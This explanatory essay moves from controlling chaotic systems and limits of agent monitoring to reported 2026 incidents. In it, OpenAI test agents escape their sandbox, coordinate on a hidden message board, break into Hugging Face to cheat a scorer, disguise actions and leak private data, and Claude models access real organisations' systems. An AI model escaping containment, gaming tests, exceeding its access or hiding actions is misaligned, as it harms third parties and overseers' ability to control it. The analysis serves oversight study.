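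Ott, Grebogi and Yorke showed in *Controlling Chaos* (1990) that the corrections can be very small. A chaotic system repeatedly passes close to repeating motions but doesn't stay on them. Their method keeps the system on one of these motions by making small, well-timed changes to a single adjustable quantity.

The system that multiplies a number by ten and drops the whole-number part shows the idea. If the number is exactly 1/9, or 0.1111..., it stays there forever, but any error grows tenfold at each step. Suppose a controller can add or subtract up to 0.1 at each step:

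1. The controller waits until the number happens to fall within 0.01 of 1/9. This takes roughly fifty steps on average.
2. Suppose the number is then 0.1151. The next number would be 0.151, so the controller subtracts 0.0399 to bring it back to 0.1111.
3. Small errors in measurement soon push the number away again, but the controller now needs only tiny corrections to keep it in place.

A controller limited to changes of 0.01 would have to wait about ten times as long to start. Ott and colleagues say that this wait and the effect of noise are important issues. Their method can work from measurements alone, without equations for the system, and experimenters soon used it to switch a physical system between two repeating motions.

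A controller has to respond quickly to manage an unstable process without predicting it. A line that *The Control of Dynamical Systems* attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann is therefore too optimistic as a general rule: "All stable processes, we shall predict. All unstable processes, we shall control." In *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994) consider systems that change as fast as the controller can respond, or faster. They calculate each correction one or more cycles in advance, so a slower controller has to predict more.

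Pinball players have no such device, so they keep the ball on the flippers and ramps instead. Heninger calls the result "a pretty boring game". Some ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and he guesses that designers added this to bring the chaos back. His limit of twelve bounces applies to a ball that nobody touches, so it doesn't limit the score of a player who keeps the ball away from the disks.

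The pharmacist can similarly ask the agent to switch one ward at a time, so that any mistake stays small enough to correct before the agent moves to the next ward.

### When correction fails

Correction comes too late after an irreversible step, such as cancelling the old supplier's orders on day 27. A monitor can hold these steps until the pharmacist approves them, but she then has to predict their effects for as long as those effects last. She may also fail to recognise that a step is irreversible. For example, the hospital can switch the old system back on after a week, but that won't help a patient who has had an allergic reaction because the system's warning label was missing.

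Delays can also make a check come too late to prevent a shortage. Suppose a wrong product code makes the software order 5 vials a day too few for a ward with 40 spare vials, which will last eight days. If a replacement order takes four days to arrive, the pharmacist has to find the error by day 4, so a weekly stock count is too late. Other effects never appear in anything she measures. For example, a stock count at the hospital would not show that a nursing home had lost its deliveries.

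An agent may also act faster than anyone can review its actions. An agent that places one order a second places 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. A pharmacist who reviews one a minute can check 480 in that time, fewer than 2%. An automatic monitor can keep up, but it only applies the rules somebody has given it. The hospital could also slow the agent down, but it would lose some of the benefit of using an agent.

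Finally, many acceptable steps can add up to an unacceptable result. A limit of 500 units per order doesn't prevent twenty orders of 500. A monitor can prevent this by keeping a running total and enforcing a limit on it, because Schneider's conditions allow a rule to depend on everything the program has done so far. But someone has to think of limiting the total. And if twenty agents each place one order under separate monitors, no monitor has the total.

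### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The tests measured how well models could exploit security flaws, but nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

The research organisation METR sent two staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI to examine what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat.

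The dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August and from the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left a first note for other agents on a shared internal service | |
| May 26 | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, a team at OpenAI saw some of this activity |
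| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service | OpenAI staff investigated an alert and advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service | OpenAI took it offline, blocked known weaknesses and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
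| July 19–20 | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI investigated an alert, connected its agents to the break-in and began stopping the tests |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its own agents were probably responsible. One of its teams had first seen agents using the message board and the internet nearly eight weeks earlier. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

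OpenAI had not expected agents on separate tasks to cooperate, or foreseen how far they would go when a task was impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

By Schneider's conditions, a monitor could have enforced the rule the agents broke, since connecting to the internet is a definite step. The assumption that staff had found every route failed when the agents got out through a shared service with flaws nobody knew about. People who stress the limits of prediction can make a strong case from this, since no method finds every flaw in every program. Two days after OpenAI finished blocking the known weaknesses, the agents had found another way out.

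After the break-in, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment. If the tests could run without it, OpenAI didn't need to find every flaw in the service. Restricting what an agent can reach avoids the general problem, just as restricting which programs it may submit does.

Chaos doesn't explain the failure either. Nobody could have predicted which agent would start the main message board, but this probably made little difference. METR found that another board had appeared about five hours earlier, and the agents had built and lost one before July 8. By then, OpenAI could have predicted a new board from its own records, if the people in charge had known what was in them.

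OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because some agents wrote that they were probably exceeding their task. However, OpenAI revised its monitoring after the incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitors would detect new kinds of misconduct.

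An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it. In June, staff received one, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the technical report shows that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI has since set a target of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In July, the agents exchanged more than 500 messages an hour on average, so they could send hundreds before anyone intervened. The break-in took days to develop, so a one-hour response would still have been fast enough, but it may be too slow for faster agents. OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases.

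Two other conditions for successful monitoring were in doubt. METR found that agents had disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see, but METR could not confirm OpenAI's claim because its investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response. Some of the damage was also irreversible, because agents copied private data into a public dataset, where others could have read it before anyone stopped the tests.

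### Anthropic's tests and later findings

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic blamed test environments that a third party had set up incorrectly.

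Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic started reading the records on July 23 and had found all three cases by the next day, so the first had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks but took no more than two days to find once someone looked. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that, according to Anthropic, two of the three organisations had not noticed either.

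Occasional checks would probably have missed these cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six of them. Someone reading runs at random would have needed to read about 55,000 (39%) for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six.

The testers failed to foresee the problem because they lacked knowledge, not because of any limit in principle. They had a false belief about their own equipment, which they could have corrected by trying to open an outside website from inside the test.

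Monitoring each step would have been harder here than in OpenAI's case, because the assigned task was to break into a fictional company, and breaking into a real one might involve exactly the same steps. A monitor designed on the testers' false assumption that the targets were fictional would have allowed every step. The testers also could not rely on the models to notice the mistake and stop. Paganini (2026), in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*, reports that the three models behaved differently from one another once there was evidence that their targets were real.

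In September, the public learned of another attack by OpenAI's agents, very similar to the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that a group of the agents had taken over a German wiki site earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured employees. If the employees are right, the public learned of the incident late because of a decision by the company, and better prediction or monitoring would not have shortened the delay.

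METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Anthropic's case supports this proposal, because the company found its own three incidents in a review it began only after OpenAI had disclosed one.
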